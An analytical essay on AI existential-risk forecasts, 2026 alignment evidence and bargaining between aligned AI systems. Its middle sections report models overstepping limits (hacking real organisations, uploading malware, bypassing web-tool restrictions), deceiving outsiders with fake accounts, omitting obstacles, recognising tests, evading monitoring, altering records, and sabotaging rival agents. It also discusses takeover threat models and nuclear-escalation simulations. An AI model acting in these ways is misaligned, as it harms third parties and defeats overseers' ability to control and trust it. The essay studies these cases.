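The book's reviewer calculated the 2.6% from five ways to avoid disaster, giving each a probability that assumes the earlier ones have failed: people might never build superintelligent agents (10%), ordinary training might align them (70%), better methods might align them (70%), a near miss might persuade people to shut the technology down (60%), or the AI might be unable to defeat humanity (20%). The chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. The reviewer did not break down the 8%, which is more relevant to this question. The reviewer also thought that most of the value humanity stands to lose would be lost in futures where people survive but do much less well than they could have. Some of those futures would count as existential catastrophes under the broad definition, so 8% would be too low under that definition.

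Charbel Raphael's 40% includes the loss of democracy, which people might later reverse, so not all of it is existential risk. Charbel Raphael put the chance of AI scheming against people at 20%, and the chance of a direct takeover at about 10% after allowing for measures to control such systems.

Some forecasts can't be split between alignment failure and coordination failure. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025, David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, gave a 70–80% chance that by 2100 humanity will have lost much of what it values. Duvenaud thought the most likely future was one in which people become partly disempowered and then fail at alignment, or lose power in a much faster takeover. If weakened institutions allowed a misaligned system to take over, both coordination failure and alignment failure would have contributed.

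### Halving the risk of takeover

Suppose alignment research halves the chance of takeover and changes nothing else. The worlds it saves can still go wrong in other ways. The simplest assumption is that they do so as often as the worlds that would have escaped takeover anyway:

new risk from other causes = (1 − new takeover risk) × (old risk from other causes ÷ (1 − old takeover risk))

Christiano gives a 22% chance of AI takeover and a 24% chance of catastrophe without one. The risk of catastrophe in the 78% of cases without a takeover is therefore 24 ÷ 78, or about 31%. If the chance of takeover were halved to 11% and that 31% stayed the same, the chance of catastrophe without a takeover would be 31% of 89%, or about 27%. The total risk would fall from 46% to 38%, and catastrophes without a takeover would account for 71% of it, up from 52%.

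Critch's figures imply a 35% risk from an early loss of control and a 50% risk of extinction later, so about 77% of the worlds that escape the first danger later go extinct. Halving the first risk to 17.5% would leave 82.5% of worlds to face the second, and at the same 77% rate, 63.5% of all worlds would go extinct later. The total risk would fall only from 85% to 81%, while the later danger's share of it would rise from 59% to 78%.

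| Forecaster | Other risk if there is no takeover | Total risk before | Total risk after | Non-takeover share before | Non-takeover share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 31% | 46% | 38% | 52% | 71% |
| Commenter on Christiano's post | 9% | 31% | 20% | 23% | 40% |
| Critch | 77% | 85% | 81% | 59% | 78% |
| Reviewer of the book | 8% | 10.6% | 9.4% | 75% | 86% |
| Alexander | 30% | 44% | 37% | 55% | 73% |

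As in the invented example, the share rises in every row simply because the other cause shrinks. The table is therefore not evidence that the five forecasters agree non-takeover risks would dominate. Their beliefs determine only where the share starts and how far it rises.

The second column is more informative. It gives the total risk that would remain if takeover became impossible, which ranges from 8% to 77%. A forecaster's final share can be large even when this risk is small. The commenter and the reviewer nearly agree about the risk, but their final shares are 40% and 86% because the commenter thinks takeover is about nine times as likely as the reviewer does.

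The same column shows how much total risk falls for each percentage point of takeover risk that alignment research removes. The reduction is about 0.9 points on the reviewer's figures and 0.7 on Christiano's. It is only 0.2 on Critch's, because most of the worlds that alignment saves from takeover would be lost later.

Christiano's 2023 figure for takeover is also out of date, given the even odds he gave in November 2026 for development at full speed. If takeover is now 50% likely and the other risk in worlds that escape it is still 31%, catastrophes without a takeover account for 24% of a total risk of 65%. Halving the risk of takeover raises their share to 48%, compared with 71% under his 2023 figures. This is only an illustration, because Christiano hasn't published a new figure for the other risks, but it shows how much the answer depends on the risk of takeover before alignment improves.

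Other risks might not stay constant, as this calculation assumes. Aligned AI might lower them by helping governments reach agreements, or raise them by obeying somebody who wants to stage a coup. Alexander's 30% also includes risk from partly misaligned AI, which better alignment should reduce. If partly misaligned AI accounted for a third of the 30%, and alignment research halved that risk too, the total would fall to 32.5% rather than 37%. Catastrophes involving neither takeover nor partial misalignment would then make up about 55% of the remaining risk.

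### Not every other catastrophe is a coordination failure

Christiano's 24 points include both wars, some of which would be coordination failures, and terrorist attacks, which usually wouldn't be. A permanent dystopia would be a coordination failure if it resulted from a race that every country regretted, but not if one ruler had wanted it. People could also drive themselves crazy without any coordination failure, using technology that nobody was competing to build.

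After the halving, the 9 points for war and terrorism become about 10, or 27% of the remaining risk. If all of those disasters counted as coordination failures and nothing else did, coordination failure's share would be 27%. If the 15 points for other damage also counted, it would be 71%. If the 9 points were mostly terrorism and the 15 mostly dictatorship, the share could be close to zero. Christiano's list isn't detailed enough to choose between these estimates.

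Critch's second figure looks closer to coordination failure, because it covers competition gradually removing people from the economy. But Critch expects successionists to help drive this process, and they would refuse an agreement to stop it. Alexander's "abhorrent regime" is similarly hard to classify. He also thinks most successful dictators would treat people well in a world of abundance, so other forecasters might count many more dictatorships as catastrophes than he does.

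The takeover figures are also an imperfect measure of technical failure. In the discussion of his post, Christiano guessed that takeover by AI that people build would be about 50% likely if nobody made any effort to avoid it, compared with 15% in his actual estimate. He doubted that "no effort" was fully coherent, since companies would want their products to work anyway. Still, the 35-point gap suggests that the risk depends heavily on what companies and governments choose to do. In Greenblatt's scenarios, too, stronger international cooperation greatly reduces the risk of takeover.

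Alexander comes closest to estimating the effect of an agreement. He gives a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause before the point of no return. If a pause removed all the danger, his 20% risk estimate would fall to 12%. He keeps it at about 20% because he thinks a pause would mostly delay the danger and is more likely in worlds that were already safer. He puts the risk "a few points" above 20% with no pause, and a few points below it when he allows for the chance of one.

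If "a few points" means two, Alexander puts the risk at 22% without a pause and 18% overall. The risk with a pause must then be about 12%, because 0.6 × 22 + 0.4 × 12 = 18. That is a little over half the risk without a pause, though part of the difference arises only because safer worlds are more likely to pause. He also estimates a difference of 20 percentage points between a really good alignment team with years to work and a mediocre team rushed by its company. Competition is an obvious reason to rush, so a large part of the takeover risk he estimates could depend on coordination, even if a pause is a poor way to provide it.

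### Estimates that start with successful alignment

A few people start by assuming some success with alignment, which the other forecasters treat as one possibility among many. In the essay comparing alignment with building the steam engine, one forecaster considers a case in which alignment is easy and methods developed on weaker AI also work on superintelligence. Even then, the forecaster gives a 10% chance that misaligned AI will cause human extinction, and calls this "ludicrously high" but much lower than the risk without those assumptions.

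If alignment methods are easy and effective, the main way to fail is by not using them. The essay describes a leading company that knows how to align superintelligence but skips the work, either because a competitor might build it first or because the chief executive wants more power. Only the first reason would make the disaster a coordination failure as well as a technical one. The author calls the 10% figure off-the-cuff and doesn't divide it between the two reasons. The figure also excludes wars and coups carried out with obedient AI, so it doesn't cover all the risk that would remain after alignment.

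In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, Robins (2025) gives an 80% chance of a utopian future if people create an aligned superintelligence, and admits that the figure is "based on nothing but vibes". P(doom) is the usual shorthand for someone's probability of an AI catastrophe. Robins's reasoning doesn't support reading the other 20% as the risk from failed coordination. Robins considered a war between rival superintelligences, found it too speculative to comment on, and then chose a number anyway.

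Robins also counts gradual disempowerment as harmless if the AI treats people well, because Robins cares about pleasure and suffering rather than who is in charge. Kulveit and colleagues would call the same outcome an enormous loss. Two forecasters could therefore expect the same events after alignment succeeds and still give very different probabilities of catastrophe.

*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* addresses the question more directly than any of these estimates but gives no probability. After reading the replies, its author concluded that humanity could survive if a handful of governments controlled superintelligent systems, though not indefinitely unless the systems found new ways to coordinate. On this view, the risk depends on how many parties have such systems and for how long, which a single percentage would not show.

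### How much the numbers can bear

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity. The forecasters mostly agree. Christiano asked readers to treat his percentages as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 33%, 50% or 66% on different days. Only his 15% estimate for takeover by AI that people build had much to do with his job. He didn't recommend deferring to that estimate, and still less to the others, which include all the non-takeover risks.

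Small changes in such guesses greatly affect the split. If Christiano moved 10 of his 46 percentage points from other damage to takeover, the non-takeover share would fall from 52% to 30%. If he moved 10 the other way, it would rise to 74%. Both changes are well within the daily variation he described, and neither would alter his 46% total.

A change of method can matter even more than a change of mind. Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, reports that the total had risen from 3.38% a year earlier, after a correction to the original 2.76%. Robins's estimate from the arguments alone rose only from 37.5% to 42.2%. In 2025, Robins had cut that estimate by a factor of more than ten, partly because humanity has survived so far and partly because AI developers and officials seemed calm. Robins now considers both reasons mistaken, and instead averages the 42.2% with the forecasts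 of people who have good records at prediction, giving them 60% of the weight. Their median for an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 0.88%:

0.88 + 0.4 × (42.22 − 0.88) = 17.42

Using the 80% weight that Robins says these forecasters had the year before would give an answer of about 9%. Robins's estimate of the chance of a good future after successful alignment stayed at 80% throughout. This belief may be more stable than the total, or nobody may have given Robins a reason to think harder about it.

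Agreement between forecasters is also weak evidence. The commenter on Christiano's post noticed that many of their numbers were similar, and guessed that this mostly showed how little information such numbers contain. People who discuss the same scenarios on the same websites are likely to make similar guesses, and people who find the subject implausible seldom publish a detailed breakdown.

Herrington's *We made a map of the doom debate* describes an online tool for estimating the danger from a single AI separately from the danger from many. Breaking the problem down helped Herrington's team notice it had overlooked that powerful, otherwise aligned AI systems could cause a catastrophe by mistake, and the team now considers such accidents significantly more likely. But the tool's division doesn't match the one between misalignment and coordination failure, since many AI systems can be misaligned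 at once and a single obedient one can start a war. The tool also includes estimates for prominent people, but an AI produced these from their public statements and the people haven't endorsed them, so they shouldn't be counted with the six forecasts above.

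## How far alignment is solved in 2026

All these forecasts depend on how well alignment methods already work. In the second half of 2026, AI companies and outside testers published detailed accounts of models doing things nobody wanted. They also reported improvements, but it is hard to tell a well-aligned model from one that can't yet do much damage, or one that behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested.

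### Why the risk looks low

In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that its models posed little danger as of July. It claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, and that it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment affecting everything a model does. If it has missed such misalignment, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that something would prevent a catastrophe. The company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

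METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI, reviewed this case in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but made no redactions.

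A rough formula shows why a low risk of this kind isn't evidence that alignment is solved:

risk of takeover = chance that a model attempts it × chance that the attempt succeeds

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model has a 1% chance of attempting a takeover and a 10% chance of succeeding if it tries. Another has a 50% chance of trying and a 0.2% chance of succeeding if it does. Both pose a risk of 0.1%. If their successors are just as inclined to try but have a 40% chance of success, the risks become 0.4% and 20%. METR's judgement rests mostly on the chance of success being small. It provides much less information about the chance of an attempt, which alignment research tries to reduce.

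Limited capability may not keep models safe for long. Anthropic shared far more non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). METR agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research. If AI speeds up AI research, developers will have less time before models are strong enough to take over.

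### What the models did

In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to find a secret piece of data on a fictional network. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that its targets were real |
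|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the main public store of Python code. Fifteen systems installed it, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database | Kept stating that it was in a simulation |
| An internal research model | Broke into unrelated organisations' accounts | Decided that it was on a copy of the entire internet, then stopped when it realised that it wasn't |
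| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared its fictional target's name, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, but assumed that it was part of the exercise |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in the same depth |

Anthropic said in July that the first three incidents looked more like operational failures, because the models seemed to think their targets were simulated. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a critic's complaint that the company also blamed the misconfiguration in a letter to Congress, which it later walked back.

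By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models were misaligned in two ways, which it called "biased reasoning" (interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on) and "recklessness" (a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm).

Anthropic got some of the evidence for biased reasoning by rerunning Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident, with stronger signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed fresh copies of the model individual outputs from the incident without the preceding history, and these copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. So the model could read the evidence correctly, but did so less often in the middle of a task.

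Anthropic found no sign in the four cases that a model had concealed its actions, coordinated with other agents or pursued a goal beyond the exercise. This counts against the idea that these models were waiting for a chance to seize power. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe. But the scan looked for models that had reached the internet, so it is weak evidence about hidden aims that never led a model to try that.

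A separate case is harder to blame on a configuration mistake, because the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for its own tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model exceeded the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Even if the model hid nothing from its testers, it tried to deceive someone outside the test.

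Both sets of tests involved hacking tasks, and in September Anthropic thought such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. In October, however, it reported failures on everyday work. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, reaching data behind a fee or an access token, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than the earlier ones.

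Anthropic classes most of these cases as "persistence", meaning that the model worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. According to a summary on the Korean PyTorch forum (2026), clearer instructions might have prevented some of them, but Anthropic accepts that people give models ambiguous tasks every day. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, 2026) describes a July case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so it did little harm, but Anthropic only told the police about it two months later.

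### Are newer models better aligned?

Anthropic built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident and tested several models in it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Biased reasoning has also generally declined across Anthropic's releases since the Claude 4 series, and adding more alignment exercises to training reduced it further on a held-out test.

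This is the best evidence that alignment can improve as models become more capable. It also suggests that alignment depends on training as well as capability, since the internal research model was about as capable as Mythos 5 but more willing to admit its biased reasoning. That model's decision to stop is weak evidence of alignment, though, because it continued its attack in most of the runs when Anthropic reran the incident.

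OpenAI's results from November are more mixed. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. They took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, substantially reduce these omissions. That helps customers, but it would be more reassuring if the models were honest without the extra instructions.

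According to OpenAI's system card, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising that it was being evaluated and was better at getting past monitoring in some tests. Both findings make the improvement on workplace tasks harder to interpret.

Suppose a model does serious harm in 80% of the tests it mistakes for real work, and in none of those it recognises as tests. If it went from recognising no tests to recognising five in every eight, its measured rate of harm would fall from 80% to 30%, but it would be just as dangerous whenever it thought nobody was testing it.

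Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In Anthropic's simulation, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. It isn't safe to assume they would have held back on the real internet, though they might have, because Mythos 5 also said that real systems were simulated. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models behave better because of better training or because they are aware of being evaluated.

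Doing well on tests for one kind of failure doesn't rule out others. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog mentions substantial progress on older simulations in which models resorted to blackmail. It then describes newer simulations in which models altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript and coached a human to act for them. In some of these, the model pursued a motive of its own, such as protecting another model. Researchers designed the newer simulations to find failures, so the results don't show that alignment is getting worse.

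### Differences between developers

No leading developer seems to have solved alignment ahead of the others. After the escapes from OpenAI's systems, CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reported similar incidents at Meta and Google.

Counting incidents is a poor way to rank these companies, because a company that searches its records thoroughly will find more than one that doesn't. Published test scores are little better. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. It is also hard to tell whether models have just learned in training to game the tests that companies report.

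Even less is known about many open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best of these are Chinese and some months behind the leading models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so it didn't cover the Chinese developers. If limited capability mainly keeps the risk low, open-weight models may lose that protection only months after the leading ones do. By then, thousands of people could have copies they are free to retrain, and retraining might undo the original developer's alignment work.

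### Which kind of partial success this is

The 2026 evidence fits worst with the idea that every system obeys its principal. None of the companies wanted its models to break into real organisations. The models in Anthropic's four incidents pursued their assigned tasks too single-mindedly, which is closer to Wiener's bottle factory than to an AI that hides its abilities until it is released. Critch's argument about obedient companies therefore describes a condition that the world hasn't reached, although systems that put their assigned task ahead of what people want are fairly close to the ones in his story.

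It is more accurate to say that alignment works but requires trade-offs. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after the incidents. Anthropic also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Nobody has published a figure for the alignment tax, and accepting these trade-offs doesn't yet ensure complete safety, as the 30% rate shows. People who think racing makes alignment and coordination failures inseparable can point to these delays as evidence that safety takes time that competitors may not allow. Anthropic cites the difficulty of testing as one reason to support a coordinated slowdown.

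The closest fit is that alignment works tolerably well for most uses at current capability levels. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger took roughly this view in November 2025, before any of these incidents, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), a post adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic. He called most current models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. Even this reading is a little generous, because METR's review shows only that failures of the methods probably can't yet cause a catastrophe, not that the methods work up to today's capability level.

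People who expect methods to fail at higher capability can also point out that Anthropic's pre-release tests did not detect misalignment this severe. This is a serious point because the company was looking for such problems and had already seen milder versions. Defenders of gradual progress can reply that Anthropic has since built tests for these failures. Narayanan and Kapoor could add that the four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated. Anthropic agrees, but thinks Claude should behave well even when other safeguards fail. The AISI case supports Anthropic's view because some useful work requires internet access.

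So the question's condition, that alignment is partly solved, is only weakly met. Alignment research has not yet removed most of the danger of takeover, and the risk that would remain if it did is still hypothetical. It would be wrong to attribute today's low risk to good alignment and conclude that the remaining danger must come from coordination failure.

### Tests of whether alignment will last

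Großmann argues that nobody can guarantee alignment, but some tests would at least distinguish well-aligned models from merely weak ones.

Developers could give the same alignment training to a series of models that differ only in capability. If harmful behaviour stayed flat or fell as capability rose, including on tests the developers had never seen, that would be some evidence that the methods will keep working. If it fell on familiar tests but rose on new ones, the models had probably just learned to pass the familiar ones. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its own report, that capabilities and inclinations may change suddenly with scale, so the series would need several large steps in capability.

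Researchers could build another test from the reruns of the Mythos 5 incident by gradually strengthening the evidence of real harm and recording when each model stops. A well-aligned model should become more cautious as soon as harm seems plausible. A model that stops only once the evidence is undeniable would be dangerous where people can't provide such clear evidence.

It would also help to test how well evaluators can find hidden flaws. One group could deliberately train some models to have them, and a second group could try to pick those models out from normal ones without knowing how many there were. Anthropic already draws on experience with deliberately flawed training in its risk report. If the second group's success rate dropped as the models became more capable, finding no flaws in the newest model would be weak evidence that it had none. If the rate stayed high, a low risk rating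 would be better evidence of alignment, and METR would have less need to rely on the models being too weak to do much harm.

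## Whether aligned AI systems would avoid conflict with each other

If alignment lasts and every powerful AI system faithfully serves its own company or government, the systems would still take on their principals' quarrels. The fact that war destroys things both sides want is not enough to show that very capable negotiators would find a better deal, since the same argument seems to show that human governments should never go to war.

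### Why rational rivals fight

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon tried to explain why rational governments sometimes fight even though war is costly. Suppose two governments want the same territory, each has a 50% chance of winning a war over it, and the war would cost each side the equivalent of 10% of the territory's value. Each can expect to get 40% of the value by fighting (50 − 10), so both would prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than 40%. Either side's share could therefore fall anywhere between 40% and 60%, a range of 20 points, which equals the war's combined cost to the two sides.

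Aligned AI systems might still fight each other for any of the three reasons Fearon gives for war. One side may be hiding its strength, one side may be unable to make a credible promise to keep a deal, or what they both want may be impossible to divide.

Uncertainty about a rival's strength can lead to war because a government may do better on average by making a low offer that a strong rival would reject. Suppose a government doesn't know whether its rival has a 50% or an 80% chance of winning a war, and that fighting would lose each side the equivalent of 10% of the disputed territory. The weaker rival would accept 40% of the territory, but the stronger one would demand at least 70%. Offering 70% guarantees peace and leaves the government with 30%. Offering 40% leaves it with 60% if the rival accepts, but with an expected 10% if the rival is strong and fights. The low offer is better on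 average as long as the chance of a strong rival is below 60%. A government that puts this chance at 30% will therefore make the low offer and accept a 30% risk of war.

A strong rival would like to prove its strength, but claiming to be strong isn't enough, because a weak rival would make the same claims. Demonstrating its strength can also destroy its advantage. For example, if a government's AI has found flaws in the other side's missile software, revealing them gives the other side a chance to fix them.

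Fearon found indivisible stakes the least convincing of his three reasons for war, because whoever gets the prize can usually compensate the loser in other ways. Control of the only superintelligence might be an exception, since its owner could later take the compensation back. But that is a problem of trust rather than indivisibility, and trust is the most worrying of the three for AI.

### A rival that is about to get stronger

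Suppose the rival's chance of winning will soon rise from 50% to 80%, and both governments know it. War still costs each side 10%.

| | Declining side gets | Rising side gets |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 40% | 40% |
| War after the shift | 10% | 70% |
| Best peaceful deal for the declining side after the shift | 30% | 70% |
| An even split that lasts | 50% | 50% |

Once the rival is stronger, it can get 70% by fighting, so it will never settle for less. The declining side can then hope for at most 30%, but it can get 40% by striking today. The rival would gladly promise to keep an even split, which both prefer to war now, but it will have every reason to break the promise later. An enforceable agreement would have saved both of them, so this war is a coordination failure in the strict sense. In general, a patient declining side prefers to strike first if:

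rise in the rival's chance of winning > combined cost of the war

Here the rise is 30 points and the combined cost is 20.

The declining side's patience matters because its rival can offer generous terms only until the shift. At best, the declining side gets everything before the shift and 30% afterwards. That deal beats war only if the period before the shift accounts for at least a seventh of everything at stake. A side that cares mainly about the next few years might take the offer, but one that plans for centuries would not.

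The formula is also somewhat reassuring about existential risk. If each side would lose 40% in a war, the rival's chance of winning would have to rise by more than 80 points to justify a first strike, which is impossible starting from 50%. Rational governments therefore have little reason to start a war they expect to ruin them both. They might still start one that they wrongly expect to do them little damage, or one that mostly harms other people. A government could expect very little damage to itself from a surprise attack that seemed likely to disable a rival's computers and missiles within an hour.

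### What AI could change

Rapid self-improvement could turn a small lead into a decisive one within months. This would make the shift in power larger and leave the rival less time to make concessions beforehand. A data centre also looks much the same from outside whatever it is training, so governments may find it hard to tell how strong a rival's AI is and could fear a shift that isn't coming.

Aligned AI systems might also come into conflict faster than institutions can respond. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) note in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that AI systems can change their behaviour in days, while laws and institutions take months or years. They imagine a Friday evening in 2027 when rival reservation systems make phantom bookings for their users and restaurants' systems overbook in response. Hundreds of people can't get dinner in "fully booked"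 restaurants with empty tables, though every system is doing its job. Restaurants can change their rules the following week, but governments might not get the chance to change theirs if their military systems reacted to each other in this way.

The number of owners matters too, as *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* warns. Nine owners, the number of nuclear-armed states, form 36 pairs, while 100 form 4,950. If each pair had a one in 10,000 chance per year of a catastrophic war, the yearly risk would be about 0.4% with nine owners and 39% with 100. This overstates the difference, because most pairs would have nothing to fight about and alliances restrain their members. Still, trust that is good enough for nine owners may not be good enough for 100.

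AI could also make promises more credible. For example, two programs might read each other's code before playing a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. If the programs are identical and cooperate only with exact copies of themselves, both will cooperate, and neither owner can gain by submitting a different program. Governments might do something similar by letting inspectors examine their AI systems, or by building systems that will keep a treaty for as long as the other side's system does.

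Nobody can yet read a neural network's intentions from its parameters, and a government could show inspectors one system and then use another. The ability to commit an AI to a course of action could also make threats more dangerous. If two sides each commit their AI to fight unless they get 60% of what is in dispute, and neither learns of the other's commitment in time, they will go to war even though both would have accepted half rather than fight.

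For reasons like these, some researchers don't want to leave the problem to the AI systems. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (stefan.torges, 2021) summarizes work for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict involving advanced AI. It argues that bargaining failure between AI systems is an existential risk that aligning each system would not sufficiently address. It also argues that today's developers are better placed to coordinate than the more far-sighted systems that will succeed them. The example above suggests one reason, since a patient side is harder to buy off.

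Developers could build separate systems designed to be compatible, or a single joint system. stefan.torges thinks a joint system would be better for the world, but that developers have at least weak reasons to prefer separate ones. A joint system would avoid the problem of rivals being unable to trust each other's promises, but like a merged AI project, it would concentrate power.

### Simulated nuclear crises

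Researchers have begun to test how language models behave when their interests conflict. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both players announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one, and only the player affected knew it was an accident.

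The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. They reached all-out nuclear war three times, twice because an accident escalated GPT-5.2's choice. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent backed down only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing.

Some games involved a rising power and a declining one, as in the worked example. In all of these, Payne found models reasoning that they should act before the balance shifted. This fits Fearon's theory, but the instructions for at least one side included a warning that its opportunity might not come again, so the idea didn't come entirely from the models.

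Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models because it was so restrained, but it won six of the eight games with a deadline, often by escalating suddenly near the end. An AI facing a deadline has less reason for restraint, as does a company that expects its next model to win outright.

Payne also suggests that credible threats can speed up a war. When Claude played itself, each side found the other highly credible, and the game reached nuclear use by turn 4 and ended on turn 7. GPT-5.2 also found its own copy highly credible, but that game lasted all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. With one game per pairing, it is hard to say whether credibility made any difference.

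The games probably exaggerate how readily these models would fight. Each game had to have a winner, so the models may have seen a concession as a step towards defeat rather than a way for both sides to do well. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much more restraint when they asked eight models to advise a government on 151 scenarios written by experts. Each model answered every version of every question five times, giving about 380,000 answers in all. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers, though the models recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22%.

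Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so the difference isn't only due to the choice of models. One possible explanation is that danger builds up as two players respond to each other, which a single question can't show. But the studies also differed in their scenarios, options and instructions.

The answers about arms control are more relevant to bargaining. Two models refused to cooperate with agreements about 70% of the time, and the most cooperative model agreed only 59% of the time. Claude was among the least aggressive models in a crisis, but it refused agreements more often than five of the other seven. But when Jensen and colleagues added a "none of the above" option to a sample of the questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 arms control answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions. The theory recommends this kind of deal, but the original yes-or-no questions left no room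 for it.

The models were also inconsistent. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43% of the time, and in 24% of cases a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a government can't predict its own AI adviser, its rivals can't either, and uncertainty about what a rival will do is one reason bargaining fails.

### Three agents and one codebase

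Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes the experiment that comes closest to a conflict between loyal agents. Researchers gave three copies of a Claude model the job of rewriting the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them that they had rivals. Only one version could run at a time, so the copies could not share what they were competing for. The researchers ran the experiment 120 times for each of several models, observing each run for four hours.

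All the models tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' work, and disguised malicious code as a rival's. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never ended. But 98% of runs with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked the others out and then let them back in. In many of the successful truces, agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a human to decide.

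In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a performance contest between the three languages. This is a sensible way to settle an indivisible dispute, though the agent working in Rust looked for seemingly neutral tests that would favour Rust. The losers accepted the result and gave up what their users had asked for.

That was probably fine here, because the users seemed to be colleagues who would want a working program more than a particular language. A government would be less pleased if its AI conceded a province after losing a contest it had arranged with the enemy's AI, and might train its next system never to give way. So peace between AI systems may depend on how much freedom their principals give them to compromise, as well as on their skill at it. Unlike colleagues, hostile governments also have no shared manager to appeal to.

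Mythos 5's truces are not good evidence that it is well aligned, because the same model uploaded malicious software to PyPI. Willingness to make peace with other agents seems partly separate from willingness to respect limits. Anthropic concludes that coordination doesn't arise automatically from intelligence or from "alignment at the individual level". The turf war supports the claim about intelligence better than the claim about alignment, because an agent that plants malware on a colleague's machine is not well aligned.

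### Agents on the same side

Agents that share a goal can still miscoordinate. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* also warns of collusion, meaning cooperation that someone else has good reason not to want.

Simple miscoordination may not be a serious problem. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026) had copies of the same model choose destinations on a grid. When two copies chose the same destination, each had to name which copy should get it, without discussing it. For five of the seven models tested, the copies agreed on the first attempt more than 90% of the time, and for the best model they agreed 99% of the time.

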